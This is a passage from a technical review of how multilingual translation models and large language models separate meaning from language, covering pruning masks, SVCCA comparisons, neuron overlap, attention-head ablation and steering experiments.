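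As another defence, both pruning studies report that related languages have similar masks. In He and colleagues' results, the masks for translating from English into Italian and into Spanish overlap most, at 55.4 percent. The lowest overlap is 47.2 percent, between Polish and Farsi, so the range is only about eight points. The Arabic mask also overlaps more with the Farsi mask (52.2 percent) than with the Hebrew one (51.0 percent). He and colleagues count all three languages as Afro-Asiatic, but Farsi is an Indo-European language that uses the Arabic script and has many Arabic loanwords. The masks may therefore reflect shared vocabulary as much as descent. Fine-tuning on similar data could also produce similar masks regardless of the original model.

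Evidence on random seeds comes from language models. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) searches GPT-2 Small for the weights that hold particular sets of facts. Searches with three different seeds shared only about 3.7 percent of their selected weights. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap expected by chance, which is low for small selections.

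*Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) uses two limits to interpret the overlap between languages' masks. The lower limit is 33 percent, the overlap between random masks that each keep half the weights. The upper limit is the overlap between masks for the same language from different seeds. For translation, one could also prune the same model for Spanish twice, with different seeds. If the two Spanish masks overlapped no more than a Spanish mask and an Italian one, the differences between the Spanish and Italian masks could be due entirely to chance.

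## Where do representations and neurons show languages converging?

Architecture searches and pruning change the model, so their results may partly reflect the change. Researchers have also left trained models unchanged, run sentences with the same meaning through them in many languages, and compared the vectors at each layer and the neurons that fire. They mostly find that representations of different source languages become more similar towards the top of the encoder, but disagree about whether these representations become language-neutral or specific to the target language.

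### Measuring how similar two languages are

In *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) compared the vectors in a 375-million-parameter Transformer that translates between English and 102 other languages. A tag in front of each source sentence specified the target language. They used the same set of nearly 3,000 test sentences in every language, so the meaning stayed constant while the language varied.

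A German sentence and its Korean translation usually differ in their number of tokens, so the researchers averaged the token vectors of each sentence. For each language and layer, this gives a table with one row per sentence. They compared the tables by singular value canonical correlation analysis, or SVCCA, which has two steps:

1. In each table, find the directions in which the vectors vary most, and keep enough of them to cover 99 percent of the variance.
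2. Find the weighted sum of the German columns and the weighted sum of the Korean columns that correlate most strongly across the sentences. Then find the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

The score is the average of these correlations. A high score means that the differences between sentences in German largely predict the differences between their Korean translations. The score can be high even when the two languages' vectors are far apart, because shifting, rotating or stretching all of one language's vectors doesn't change it.

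A small invented example shows how much this matters. Let the English vectors for "sun", "moon" and "rain" be (1, 0), (3, 0) and (5, 0), and let the Korean ones be the same with 5 added to the second number:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of "sun" in English and in Korean | 0.20 |
| Cosine similarity of "sun" and "rain" in English | 1.00 |
| SVCCA similarity of English and Korean | 1.00 |
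| Share of the total variance due to language | 70% |

English "sun" is much closer to English "rain" than to Korean "sun" by cosine similarity, yet the two languages are identical by SVCCA. Neither measure is wrong, but two researchers could use them on these six vectors and reach opposite conclusions about whether the languages share a representation.

SVCCA scores also need to be compared with chance, because the second step picks out any correlations that exist, including accidental ones. With 3,000 sentences and 1,024 dimensions (the usual size for this type of Transformer), even two sets of random vectors would have an average squared correlation of about a third. The first step reduces this chance correlation by discarding dimensions, but it may discard more in some layers than in others, which makes small differences between layers hard to interpret.

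When the model translated into English, the similarity between source languages rose from the bottom of the encoder to the top, but was still far from perfect there. When it translated out of English, the input was the same English sentence with a different tag for each target language, and its vectors moved further apart toward the top of the encoder, depending on the target language. In the decoder, the vectors for English output diverged according to the source language. Kudugunta and colleagues conclude that the change from source to target is gradual and that the boundary between encoder and decoder is blurry.

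Related languages had similar vectors, even when they used different scripts. Serbian and Croatian had no tokens in common because the data had Serbian in Cyrillic and Croatian in Latin script, yet they were each other's nearest neighbours before the first encoder layer. By the top of the encoder, their vectors nearly coincided. More generally, script had less influence on the vectors in higher encoder layers, and language family had more.

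There are two possible explanations for why source languages converge in translation into English. The encoder may discard what is specific to the source language and keep the meaning, or it may turn every sentence into something like English. Comparing German-to-English with Korean-to-English can't distinguish these explanations, because the target is English in both cases.

### A sentence translated into itself

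To get a reference point for how the model represents English, Qu and colleagues gave it an English sentence with the English tag, which they call an identity pair. The model had never seen this direction in training. It didn't simply copy the input, since short sentences came out unchanged but long ones had a few different words. On the Europarl data, English to English scored 73.49 BLEU and German to German 61.04, compared with 36.63 for English to German. They therefore treat the vectors of an identity pair as the model's best representation of a language. This is less convincing for Turkish, which scored only 36.58 when translated into itself.

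With identity pairs, one can vary the source language and the tag separately:

| Comparison | Source language | Target tag |
|---|---|---|
| English→English with German→English | Different | Same |
| English→English with English→German | Same | Different |
| English→English with German→German | Different | Different |

Similarity in the first comparison rose steadily through the six encoder layers, and in the top two the target language was the main influence on the vectors. Encoders with eight and ten layers behaved the same way. The second and third comparisons had scores close to each other, and the third was higher at some layers. Using the same English sentence for both inputs therefore hardly increases their similarity when their target-language tags differ. This is good evidence that the upper encoder layers represent a sentence largely according to its target language.

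It is weaker evidence that the encoder has no language-neutral content, which Qu and colleagues also conclude. They plotted the token vectors for one sentence about social networking sites in several languages, and tokens with the same meaning formed clusters. The variance they report was 1.45 before the first encoder layer. At the encoder's output it was 0.09 when every version had the English tag, and 0.13 when each had the tag of its own language. They emphasise the difference between the last two figures. But the variance fell by more than 90 percent in both cases, so most of the alignment didn't depend on a common target language. (One sentence is a small sample, and plots of this kind preserve neighbours better than distances.)

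Identity pairs also require a model trained on the language as both source and target. The researchers trained another model in which Italian was only ever a source language and Dutch only ever a target language, and used German for comparison. The vectors still moved towards the target language, but the source language had relatively more influence than before, so some of the effect may depend on training in both directions.

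### Concept plus language in NLLB-200

The most detailed recent study uses a model whose encoder never receives the target tag. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, took the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200 and gave it the words for 101 basic concepts, such as "water", "dog" and "we", in 135 languages. They come from the Swadesh list, which linguists use to compare languages because its words are rarely borrowed. The vector e for concept c in language ℓ is divided into four parts:

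e(c, ℓ) = overall average + concept(c) + shift(ℓ) + remainder(c, ℓ)

The concept part for "water" is the average vector for "water" across all languages, minus the overall average. The language shift for Korean is the average vector for all Korean words, minus the overall average. The remainder is whatever these don't explain, such as anything peculiar to the Korean word for "water".

Mathewson entered the words in two ways, alone and in the English sentence "I saw a … near the river". In both cases the source tag named the word's own language, and only the vectors of the word's own tokens counted. The shares of the variance were:

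| Part | Word alone | Word in the English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Language shift | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Remainder | 29.6% | 31.8% |

In the last column, the context was English for every language, so self-attention mixed the same English words into the Korean vector and the Swahili one, which must have made them more alike. The column therefore doesn't show that language hardly matters once a word has a context. An isolated word is also an unusual input for a translation model. The share for ordinary Korean or Swahili sentences could lie between the two figures or outside them, and Mathewson recommends measuring it next on parallel sentences in each language.

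The result for isolated words does not have this problem. The average distance between different concepts was only 1.15 times the average distance between languages for the same concept. Shuffling the concepts within each language gave a ratio of 1.01, so the raw vectors were barely organised by meaning. After subtracting each language's average vector, the ratio was 2.46, or 2.60 for pairs of languages with different scripts. Much of the difference between languages is therefore a constant shift shared by all of a language's words, as in the example of "sun" and "rain". These shifts occupied about 13 dimensions by a standard estimate, compared with 39 for the concepts.

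The formula is still only an approximation, and its remainders aren't just noise. Within the same language, the remainders for "man" and "woman" tended to point in the same direction, as did those for 14 other pairs of related concepts. In the English sentence, the average cosine similarity was 0.17 for related pairs and zero for unrelated pairs such as "tree" and "red". The adjustment for each language apparently varies between groups of related concepts, so a single shift can't capture it.

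Some concepts converge far more than others, which an overall figure for convergence hides. After a correction that removes the directions common to nearly all vectors, the average similarity between languages was 0.91 for "night" and 0.12 for "louse". Words for people averaged 0.77, while pronouns and words like "this" averaged 0.45, which makes sense because languages divide up pronouns differently. The 40 languages with the most resources were also closer to the rest than the other 95 were.

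### Which layer is the peak?

To locate the convergence, Mathewson repeated the measurement at each of the 12 encoder layers, using 39 of the languages and only the English sentence. With the layers numbered from 0, the average similarity between languages for the same concept was 0.35 at layer 0, rose to 0.86 at layer 10 and fell to 0.80 at layer 11. The peak is therefore at the second-to-last layer. But the average distances in the upper half of the encoder allow another reading:

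| Layer | Same concept, different languages | Different concepts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.240 | 0.466 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.136 | 0.462 | 3.4 |
| 11 | 0.198 | 0.680 | 3.4 |

Between layers 6 and 10, the distance between languages shrank while the distance between concepts stayed the same. The last layer then increased both distances by almost the same factor. Relative to the distance between concepts, the languages were therefore as close at layer 11 as at layer 10, and after subtracting the language averages, the ratio was slightly better at layer 11 (4.01 against 3.89). Whether convergence peaks at layer 10 or continues to the end of the encoder depends on whether one measures absolute or relative distance.

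The fall at the last layer also came from particular kinds of words. Similarity dropped by 0.15 for pronouns and 0.09 for verbs, but nouns such as "rain", "tree" and "dog" were most similar in the last layer. Mathewson suggests that the encoder is preparing grammatical details such as person and number for the decoder. The English sentence may also have caused the fall, because its gap is for a noun and other words can make it ungrammatical, as in "I saw a we near the river". Repeating the layer measurement with isolated words would show whether the fall occurs without the sentence.

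### Does the position of the tag explain the disagreement?

NLLB-200's encoder can't move a sentence towards the target language because, unlike the encoders that Kudugunta and colleagues and Qu and colleagues studied, it doesn't receive the target tag. The findings are therefore compatible. Source languages converge in the upper encoder layers of both types of model, but where they converge can depend on the target language only if the encoder receives the tag.

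The most direct evidence comes from an appendix in which Qu and colleagues fine-tuned M2M-100 and mBART-50, which, like NLLB-200, give the encoder only a source tag. The similarity between different source languages at the encoder's output, on a scale to 100, was still considerable:

| Source languages | M2M-100 | mBART-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Arabic | 79.66 | 63.97 |
| Hebrew and Vietnamese | 81.50 | 69.17 |

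Languages from different families can thus get similar vectors even when there is no target language for the vectors to move towards. The two models place their tags the same way but differ by 12 to 16 points, so tag placement can't be the only influence. M2M-100 learned from many language pairs that didn't include English, which may have forced its encoder to treat languages more alike.

Tag placement also doesn't establish that the languages in NLLB-200 converge on a neutral representation. They might all be converging on English, or on an average of the languages with the most data. Subtracting each language's average vector can't reveal this, because it removes the information about where each language lies. One could instead check whether Korean and Swahili vectors approach the English ones faster than they approach each other through the encoder's layers. The words would have to appear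 alone or in sentences in their own language, since an English sentence would bias the result.

The studies also differ in their measures and training data. One compares words by cosine distance, while the others compare whole sentences by SVCCA. Qu and colleagues use a variant of SVCCA that scores each sentence separately and averages the scores. The training data ranges from strictly English-centred to thousands of directions. A clean test would train the same model on the same data with each tag placement and apply the same measure throughout. Wu and colleagues' models, trained with four tag placements, would be suitable.

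### Which neurons fire

Vectors can be similar even when different neurons produced them, so Tan and colleagues looked at the neurons in the feed-forward layers instead. They trained a 439-million-parameter model on 30 languages paired with English, with language tags placed as in M2M-100. They ran validation sentences through it and recorded which neurons fired.

Their selection rule works on one translation direction and one layer at a time. A neuron scores a point for every sentence in which it fires on at least one token. The rule selects neurons from the highest score down until they have at least 95 percent of all points. For example, if four neurons fire in 100, 80, 15 and 5 sentences, the total is 200 points and the target is 190. The first three neurons have 195 points, so the rule selects them and leaves out the fourth. The overlap between two directions is the number of neurons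 in both sets divided by the number in either.

In the encoder, the overlap between source languages grew from the bottom layer to the top, for related and unrelated languages alike. In the decoder, the overlap between target languages shrank. In the first decoder layer, languages of the same family shared the most neurons, including Arabic and Hebrew, which use different scripts. Maltese, a Semitic language with many Italian loanwords, also overlapped strongly with the Romance languages. The encoder trend agrees with the findings on vectors. The decoder trend fits the results for NLLB-200, where the experts selected by the gate differed most between languages in the last expert layer.

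Under this rule, a neuron that fires on a single comma counts as much as one that fires on every word, so a long sentence can add many neurons to the set. Languages that the tokenizer splits into more pieces will tend to have larger sets for this reason alone.

The overlap expected by chance is also high, and it grows with the size of the sets. If each set contains a share p of a layer's neurons, two random sets have an expected overlap of p/(2 − p), which is 43 percent when the sets contain 60 percent of the neurons and 67 percent when they contain 80 percent. Part of the rise in overlap through the encoder could therefore come from more neurons being active in the upper layers. Dividing each overlap by its chance value would correct for this. The grouping by language family is more reliable, since differences in set size are unlikely to reproduce the family tree.

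### Neurons at different steps of a translation

At the first step, a decoder has the encoder's vectors and a start token. At the eleventh, it also has ten words of its own output, which already show the output language. Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026), in *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control...*, therefore measured neurons separately at several steps.

They studied SeamlessM4T v2 in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. The model accepts speech or text and has one text decoder for both. They counted every number in a layer's intermediate vectors as a neuron, including those in attention. They ranked the neurons by how well their average value up to a given step separates one language from the other four, and kept the top 1,000 for each language.

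In the first experiment, the output was always English and the input language varied. The researchers selected neurons once from speech and once from text, then compared the two selections. A neuron that represents German as such should appear in both. In the lower two rows, 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means that all of the overlap is of that kind:

| | Step 1 | Step 6 | Step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
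| Neurons selected from both speech and text | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| Overlap within the same language | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Overlap between similar languages | −0.17 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

At the first step, German neurons from speech overlapped mainly with German neurons from text. Later they also overlapped with those of similar languages. Almost all of this change had happened by the third step.

The controls weaken this result. Neurons from the middle of the ranking, which shouldn't be specific to any language, had a higher same-language score at the first step (0.81). Randomly selected neurons also overlapped more between speech and text overall, at 14 to 15 percent. In Qwen2-Audio, a speech and text model without a separate encoder–decoder structure, 45 to 47 percent of the neurons appeared in both selections, and the pattern didn't change from step to step.

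The second experiment is more persuasive because it intervenes. Nakai and colleagues selected neurons while SeamlessM4T transcribed speech, so that the output language varied as well. They took the 1,000 highest-ranked and 1,000 lowest-ranked neurons for a language and fixed them at their median values while the model processed another language. They then counted how much of the output was in the new language's script, for eight combinations of a European and an Asian language:

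| Step at which the neurons were selected | Transcribing speech | Repeating text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under 3% |
| 6 | 68% | 27% |
| 11 | 81% | 40% |

Fixing random or mid-ranked neurons had practically no effect. The neurons that did affect text had been selected using speech, which suggests that the two tasks partly use the same mechanism to control the output language.

Text in the new script could still be nonsense, so the researchers also read 100 outputs, most of them from interventions between German and Chinese. With neurons from step 11, 84 percent of the tokens in transcriptions were in the new language and fitted the meaning, but half of these transcriptions got stuck repeating themselves. The intervention changed syntax much less reliably than words, and the transcriptions that didn't get stuck often kept the old language's grammar. In one, the words of a German sentence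 came out in Chinese, but the verb for "hear" stayed at the end, where German puts it.

### Why the first step can mislead

In the first experiment, the language-selective neurons were mostly in self-attention at decoding step 1 and mostly in cross-attention at step 11. Measuring only step 1 would therefore have pointed to the wrong part of the decoder. It would also have identified neurons that separate the languages but hardly affect the output when changed. The decoder has not yet produced any words at step 1, so a neuron can distinguish German by reacting to little more than a language tag. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that tags may add noise to their selection.

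A simpler possible explanation is that later selections work better partly because they use more data. The score at step 11 is an average over 11 positions, while the score at step 1 comes from one. Selecting neurons from the eleventh position alone would separate the two explanations. The advantage of later steps may also be specific to SeamlessM4T, because in Qwen2-Audio the interventions were much weaker overall and, if anything, worked slightly better with neurons from the first step.

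The experiment shows only that intervening on neurons selected at the first step is a poor way to change the language. The step itself may still matter for the choice of language, since Yang and colleagues found that a translation that begins in the wrong language tends to continue in it.

Nakai and colleagues count Tan and colleagues among those who measured only the first step, but Tan and colleagues describe recording each neuron over all tokens of each validation sentence. If so, their overlap scores would combine the first word with all the later ones, and couldn't show whether a decoder layer used language-specific neurons for the first word and common ones afterwards, or the other way round.

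### What observation leaves open

Like the neurons from step 1, vectors can differ between languages in ways that are easy to detect but have no effect on the output. The encoder's output reaches the decoder through the key and value matrices of cross-attention, which may remove a direction that accounts for a quarter of the variance and amplify one that accounts for a hundredth. So the language shift in NLLB-200 could be essential for translation, or the decoder may never use it.

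Some of the observations have led to changes in training. Qu and colleagues added a small learned vector for the target language at the second-highest encoder layer, to push sentences further towards the target's region. Zero-shot BLEU rose on all three datasets, while the average supervised scores changed by at most 0.22 points:

| Dataset | Plain model, zero-shot BLEU | With the added vector |
|---|---|---|
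| Europarl | 24.65 | 26.09 |
| TED talks | 11.98 | 13.20 |
| OPUS-100 | 5.04 | 7.92 |

The vector helped most at that layer and much less at lower ones, which fits the finding that the target language dominates near the top. But an extra signal about the target language might improve zero-shot translation even if the region were irrelevant. In M2M-100, whose encoder otherwise has no such signal, the same addition made almost no difference (17.52 BLEU versus 17.46 for ordinary fine-tuning).

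Tan and colleagues continued training their model with each direction restricted to its selected neurons, which raised the average score by 1.3 BLEU. Random selections lowered it by 0.2. Restricting only the encoder or only the decoder raised it by 1.0 in both cases, although the overlap between selections grows through the encoder and shrinks through the decoder. These results show that the selections help further training, but as with the pruning masks, they don't show that the original model depended on the selected neurons.

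One could test the trained model by editing the vectors between encoder and decoder. In NLLB-200, this would mean encoding a Spanish sentence, subtracting the Spanish shift, adding the Korean one and letting the decoder translate the result into English. If the translation stayed the same, the decoder would apparently be using the concept part and ignoring the shift. If it got worse, either the shift would matter or the edited vectors would be too unlike those the decoder saw in training. A random shift of the same length could serve as a control.

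In a model with the target tag on the encoder, the corresponding edit would subtract the average difference that the German tag makes and add the one that the Dutch tag makes. If the model then translated into Dutch, that would show that the target region found by Qu and colleagues controls the output language. If the output stayed German, the decoder would be getting the target language from something the edit left unchanged, such as the tag's own vector if only the word vectors were edited.

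## Do translating language models separate meaning from language in the same way?

An encoder-decoder model has a natural place to edit a sentence, between the encoder that processes it and the decoder that translates it. Large language models have no such boundary. But researchers have removed parts of them that help preserve meaning while leaving the language-selecting parts in place, an experiment Qu and Watanabe didn't try on their models.

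### One stack of layers for both languages

Most language models have only a decoder, so they have no cross-attention. They translate by continuing a prompt, which might contain an instruction, an English sentence and the start of an answer. Self-attention lets each token draw on all the tokens before it, so the model can use the English sentence directly when it generates a French word.

Each attention layer therefore does work that an encoder-decoder divides among encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention and cross-attention. Each feed-forward layer also processes both the source sentence and the translation. Layer 14, for example, acts as part of an encoder on the English words and as part of a decoder on the French ones. If removing it ruins the translation, the loss of either role could be the cause.

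The order of the prompt matters in the same way as the placement of a language tag. If the request for French comes after the English sentence, the vectors for the English words can't depend on it, as in NLLB-200's encoder. The prompts in *Translation Heads* put the request first, so those vectors can depend on it.

### Finding heads by patching

That paper studies models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. Its main model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, translates between English and Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof, in both directions. The method is activation patching, which copies the output of one part of a model from one run into another. (Causal tracing, which Hase and colleagues used to locate facts, is a version of it.)

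For English to French, a clean prompt has five English sentences with their French translations, followed by a sixth sentence to translate. There are two ways to damage it:

- The example translations are correct but in a mixture of other languages, so they no longer show which language to write.
- The example answers are unrelated French sentences, so they no longer show that the task is translation.

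The researchers run a damaged prompt, replace one attention head's output with its average over clean prompts, and measure

Δ = log P(correct next token, head replaced) − log P(correct next token, head unchanged)

If the replacement doubles the probability of the correct token, Δ is 0.69. Heads with a high Δ on the first kind of damaged prompt are "language heads", and those with a high Δ on the second are "translation heads".

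Only 5 to 10 heads of each kind stood out, and they were largely the same for all 20 directions. The top 5 percent of language heads and the top 5 percent of translation heads overlapped by 0.13, on the same measure used for Tan and colleagues' neurons. Random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.03 on average, so the two kinds are mostly separate but not independent.

### Removing one kind at a time

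To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers set the outputs of 1 percent of all heads to zero and gave the model an ordinary instruction to translate:

| Heads removed | Translating out of English | Translating into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Output switches between languages and quality collapses | Output stays in English and quality falls gradually |
| Translation heads | Quality falls more gradually | Output stays in English and quality collapses |

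Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. Without language heads, one French translation switched to English mid-sentence: "un homme appelé Aristarchus said that the Solar System moved around the Sun". Another switched from French to Spanish and then to English. Without translation heads, two sentences about science and the scientific method became one short French sentence about understanding the world around us.

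For translation out of English, this comes close to a double dissociation between meaning and language, of which the Triangle experiment provides only half. When the model translates into English, neither removal changes the output language. The researchers think English is the model's default because it dominates the training data. The ablated Triangle model also fell back on the language its training favoured, but it wrote complete Dutch sentences where it should have written German, instead of switching languages partway through.

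The printed examples show a less clean separation of meaning from language than the table does. Without language heads, the model turned the two sentences about science into an English paragraph defining the scientific method, so it lost the meaning as well as the language. Without translation heads, the model often repeated the source sentence, so when the source was English, the output was also in the wrong language.

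It is also doubtful that translation heads carry the meaning of the sentence. The damaged prompts leave the sixth sentence intact and hide only the fact that the answers should be translations. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model an English sentence with no instruction or examples and added the average outputs of 1 percent of the heads of each kind. The model then translated out of English with an average score of 34.9 BLEU. (With five examples in the prompt it scored 37.51, but that average appears to include the easier directions into English.) The added vectors were the same for every sentence, so they can't have contained the meaning of any particular one. They must have indicated that the task was translation and which language to use.

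Translation heads therefore seem to select a task, much as language heads select a language. They may also carry content, but the experiments don't separate the two roles, because removing a head deletes everything it computes. The experiments also remove only attention heads, so they don't show whether the feed-forward layers hold the meaning, as Qu and Watanabe believe.

The average outputs from one translation direction also worked in others. The translation vectors for almost any language pair could replace those for another, except where Wolof was involved. The language vectors were similar mainly for pairs with the same target language. The words that the language vectors promote suggest that these vectors contain more than an instruction to write in a particular language. In a smaller Gemma 3 model, the Swahili vector promoted "Tanzania" and "Kenya", and the Portuguese one promoted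 "soccer".

### Heads that also answer questions

*Translation Heads* measures the effects of removal only on translation. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) also tests other tasks. It proposes that language models translate mostly by converting a sentence into an interlingua, a representation common to all languages, and generating the translation from it, with the same mechanisms that they use within a single language.

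They searched Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B for heads that respond to the content of the source sentence. For a correct translation r, they measured

M = log P(r | its own source sentence) − log P(r | a different source sentence)

and estimated how much of M passes through each head by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the head's outputs in the two cases. This is quick, but unlike integrated gradients, it can miss a head whose effect has levelled off.

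The ten most important heads in Llama were all in layers 13 and 14 of 32. Nine ranked in the top 30 for all 56 translation directions between eight languages, and the tenth for 55. Their effects were several times smaller when the model only had to copy a sentence in the same language. These heads are better candidates for carrying meaning than the ones in *Translation Heads*, because the researchers chose them by changing the sentence rather than the examples.

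Brinton and colleagues then replaced the outputs of ten heads with their averages. BLEU fell by about twice as much as when they did this to ten random heads from the same layers. On multiple-choice knowledge questions in a single language, the model's preference for the right answer also weakened more than with random heads. On grammar, however, the top translation heads mattered no more than random ones. The scores below show how strongly the models prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, averaged over eight languages:

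| Heads removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Aya-23-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.64 | 7.08 |
| Ten that most favour the correct translation | −0.092 | −0.026 |
| Ten random heads from the same layers | −0.069 | −0.045 |
| Ten that most oppose the correct translation | +0.179 | +0.072 |
| Ten random heads from the same layers | −0.006 | −0.024 |

Removing the top heads lowered the score in all eight languages, and Brinton and colleagues argue that this consistency suggests reuse. But removing random heads also lowered it in seven. The fourth row is more persuasive, because removing heads that work against correct translations made both models better at preferring grammatical sentences in every language.

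The heads may retrieve content from earlier in the text, which both translation and multiple-choice questions require, while the grammar test only measures how probable a sentence is. If so, the heads would be general-purpose components that translation also needs. Li and Subramani found the same for whole heads and feed-forward layers in other tasks.

Two further arguments in the paper don't involve removing anything. The first is that one can predict a language pair's BLEU score from one number for its source language and one for its target language. These numbers account for 93 percent of the variation between pairs in Llama and 88 percent in Aya, so little variation is left for pair-specific mechanisms to explain. This is good evidence against a separate mechanism for every pair, but a translation-only mechanism shared by all pairs would produce the same pattern.

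The second is that text in one language can improve translation almost as much as translated sentences can. After further training on text that was mostly Xhosa, with no translations, Llama's score for Xhosa to English rose from 16.84 to 24.81. Training on Xhosa–English sentence pairs raised it to 24.88. For English to Xhosa, the scores were 1.39 before training, 2.49 with untranslated text and 4.25 with sentence pairs, so untranslated text brought less than half the gain that sentence pairs did. It apparently helped Llama more with reading Xhosa than with writing it on request.

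### Neurons that move sentences between languages

Feed-forward layers are closer to what Qu and Watanabe studied. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, suggest that some feed-forward neurons move a sentence's vector out of the region typical of its language into a common region, and that others in later layers move it back. They examined Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian in three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

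They scored each neuron by how much closer its contribution, the activation a times the value v, brings the running vector h to the centre C of a region:

score = average of [cos(h + a·v, C) − cos(h, C)]

To find neurons that move vectors into the common region, they took its centre to be the midpoint between English and the other language. The method therefore assumes that the common region lies near English, so it can't test that assumption.

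In Llama 3 8B, the top 1,000 neurons for moving Dutch into the common region and the top 1,000 for moving Italian into it had an overlap of 0.75. For the neurons that move vectors back out, the overlap was 0.51. For Japanese and Dutch, the overlap was 0.39 for moving in and 0.23 for moving out. All four overlaps are far above chance. Tan and colleagues found a similar trend between the encoder and the decoder of a translation model.

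Switching off the 1,000 inward-moving neurons, 0.2 percent of the total, removed much of the difference in similarity between translated sentence pairs and unrelated ones. It also harmed question answering, but not in the order one would expect. On questions that the model had answered reasonably well (an average word-overlap score of about 0.65 out of 1), the score fell as follows:

| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
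|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inward-moving neurons off | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Random neurons off | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Tezuka and Inoue report that Dutch and Italian start close to English, while Japanese and Korean start much further away. If the damage came from leaving sentences outside the common region, Japanese and Korean should be affected most. They were affected least, so the neurons probably do something else that question answering needs. The main experiments don't include translation.

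### Does the common region have to be English?

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models with different shares of English so that they did not have to assume English is central. A cross-layer transcoder is a separate network that imitates a model's feed-forward layers using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature takes the running vector at one layer as input and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones.

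Their main models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and learned from English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text. To measure how multilingual a feature is, the researchers calculated the share p of its activity that falls in each language l, and then the entropy

H = −Σₗ pₗ log pₗ

This measure is zero for a feature that responds to only one language and highest for one that responds equally to all five. On average it was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end, whether English made up 90 percent of the training data or 20 percent. A model trained without any English showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore don't depend on English, although the features of other languages overlapped more with the English ones when the data contained more English. Models with four layers didn't show the rise and fall.

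To change the output language, Harrasse and colleagues switched off one language's features in the last layers and added those of another. The right word in the new language moved up the model's ranking, but getting it to the top usually took further changes or a search for the right strength. The prompts were unfinished sentences, such as a list of the seasons, so the result is about choosing the language of the next word rather than translating a text.

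### Features that recur without controlling translation

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested in Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion) whether features that are active whenever a model translates, whatever the languages, are part of a common translation mechanism. It used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's running vector as a sum of a few active features, to look for features in four settings: English to Chinese, Chinese to English, and Chinese to Japanese with the instruction in either Chinese or English. In each model, 22 features recurred in all four settings; the equal counts are a coincidence.

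Next, they doubled each feature or set it to zero at the last token of the prompt and measured the change in COMET. A feature that promotes translation should raise the score when doubled and lower it when zeroed. In Gemma 2, only one feature did both in all four settings. Doubling it raised COMET by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and zeroing it lowered COMET by 0.5 to 5.9 points. It also worked in all 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language they tried, including some without English.

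Nguyen and colleagues also report one such feature in Gemma 3, but the division is less sharp. Six of the other 21 features also had the expected sign in every setting, with smaller effects. Removing one of the remaining features lowered COMET by 10 to 20 points, but doubling it also lowered the score, so the feature matters a great deal for translation but does not act as a switch for it.

The successful feature in Gemma 2 seems to control whether the model translates at all. For English to Chinese, 35.6 percent of the outputs were not recognisably in Chinese. Doubling the feature reduced this to 21.9 percent, and removing it raised it to 52.9 percent. In one case, after the feature was removed, the model described a news article in English instead of translating it. A language identification program would count that as off-target output, even though it isn't a translation into the wrong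 language. Removing a language-specific part can therefore look the same as removing a part that starts the task, unless someone reads the outputs or rescores them.

### When a readable direction controls the language

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) asks whether a direction that distinguishes two languages can also control which one a model writes. Srivastav tested seven language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on the pairs English–Chinese, English–Spanish and Chinese–Spanish. The models responded to sentences rather than translating them. At each layer, Srivastav took whichever main direction of variation best separated the two languages and either added a multiple of it or removed it.

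Adding it worked in all seven models. In a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, 99.4 percent of the characters in responses to English prompts were Chinese after a strong push at layer 18, compared with 2.7 percent after a random push of the same size. The best layers varied with the model, the language pair and the direction.

Removing the direction usually had little effect. When the same model responded to Chinese prompts, 89 percent of the characters were Chinese, and the figure hardly changed when Srivastav removed the direction from an early or middle layer. Removing it from the last layer reduced the figure to 17.6 percent, as the model shifted back towards English. The removal places the vector midway between the two languages, so it doesn't itself push towards English. So a direction can be enough to change the language at a layer where the model doesn't need it, perhaps because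 other directions contain the same information or later layers recover that information from the preceding text.

Pushing harder can also stop the model from giving valid answers. On 200 science questions in English, the Qwen model's accuracy was 92 percent. A moderate push made it reason in Chinese 98 percent of the time and lowered accuracy to 80.5 percent, mostly because some responses contained no valid answer. With a strong push, every response was in Chinese and none contained a valid answer.

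### Which findings hold in both architectures

Several results now have counterparts in encoder-decoders and language models, though the experiments are rarely the same:

| Finding | Encoder-decoders | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Languages converge, then separate | Vectors and neurons converge up the encoder, and neurons separate in the decoder | Features are most multilingual in the middle layers |
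| Without the parts that select a language, the model falls back on one that training favoured | Dutch instead of German on Triangle | English, often partway through a sentence |
| Changing a few internal values can switch the output language | Neurons in SeamlessM4T | Directions in seven models |
| Parts that distinguish languages or recur across them may not control the output | Neurons selected at the first decoding step | Most recurring features in Gemma 2 |
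| Removing other parts harms the meaning but leaves the language intact | No direct test | Translation heads, with exceptions |
| Parts important for translation also serve tasks in one language | No test by removal | Knowledge questions, but not clearly grammar |
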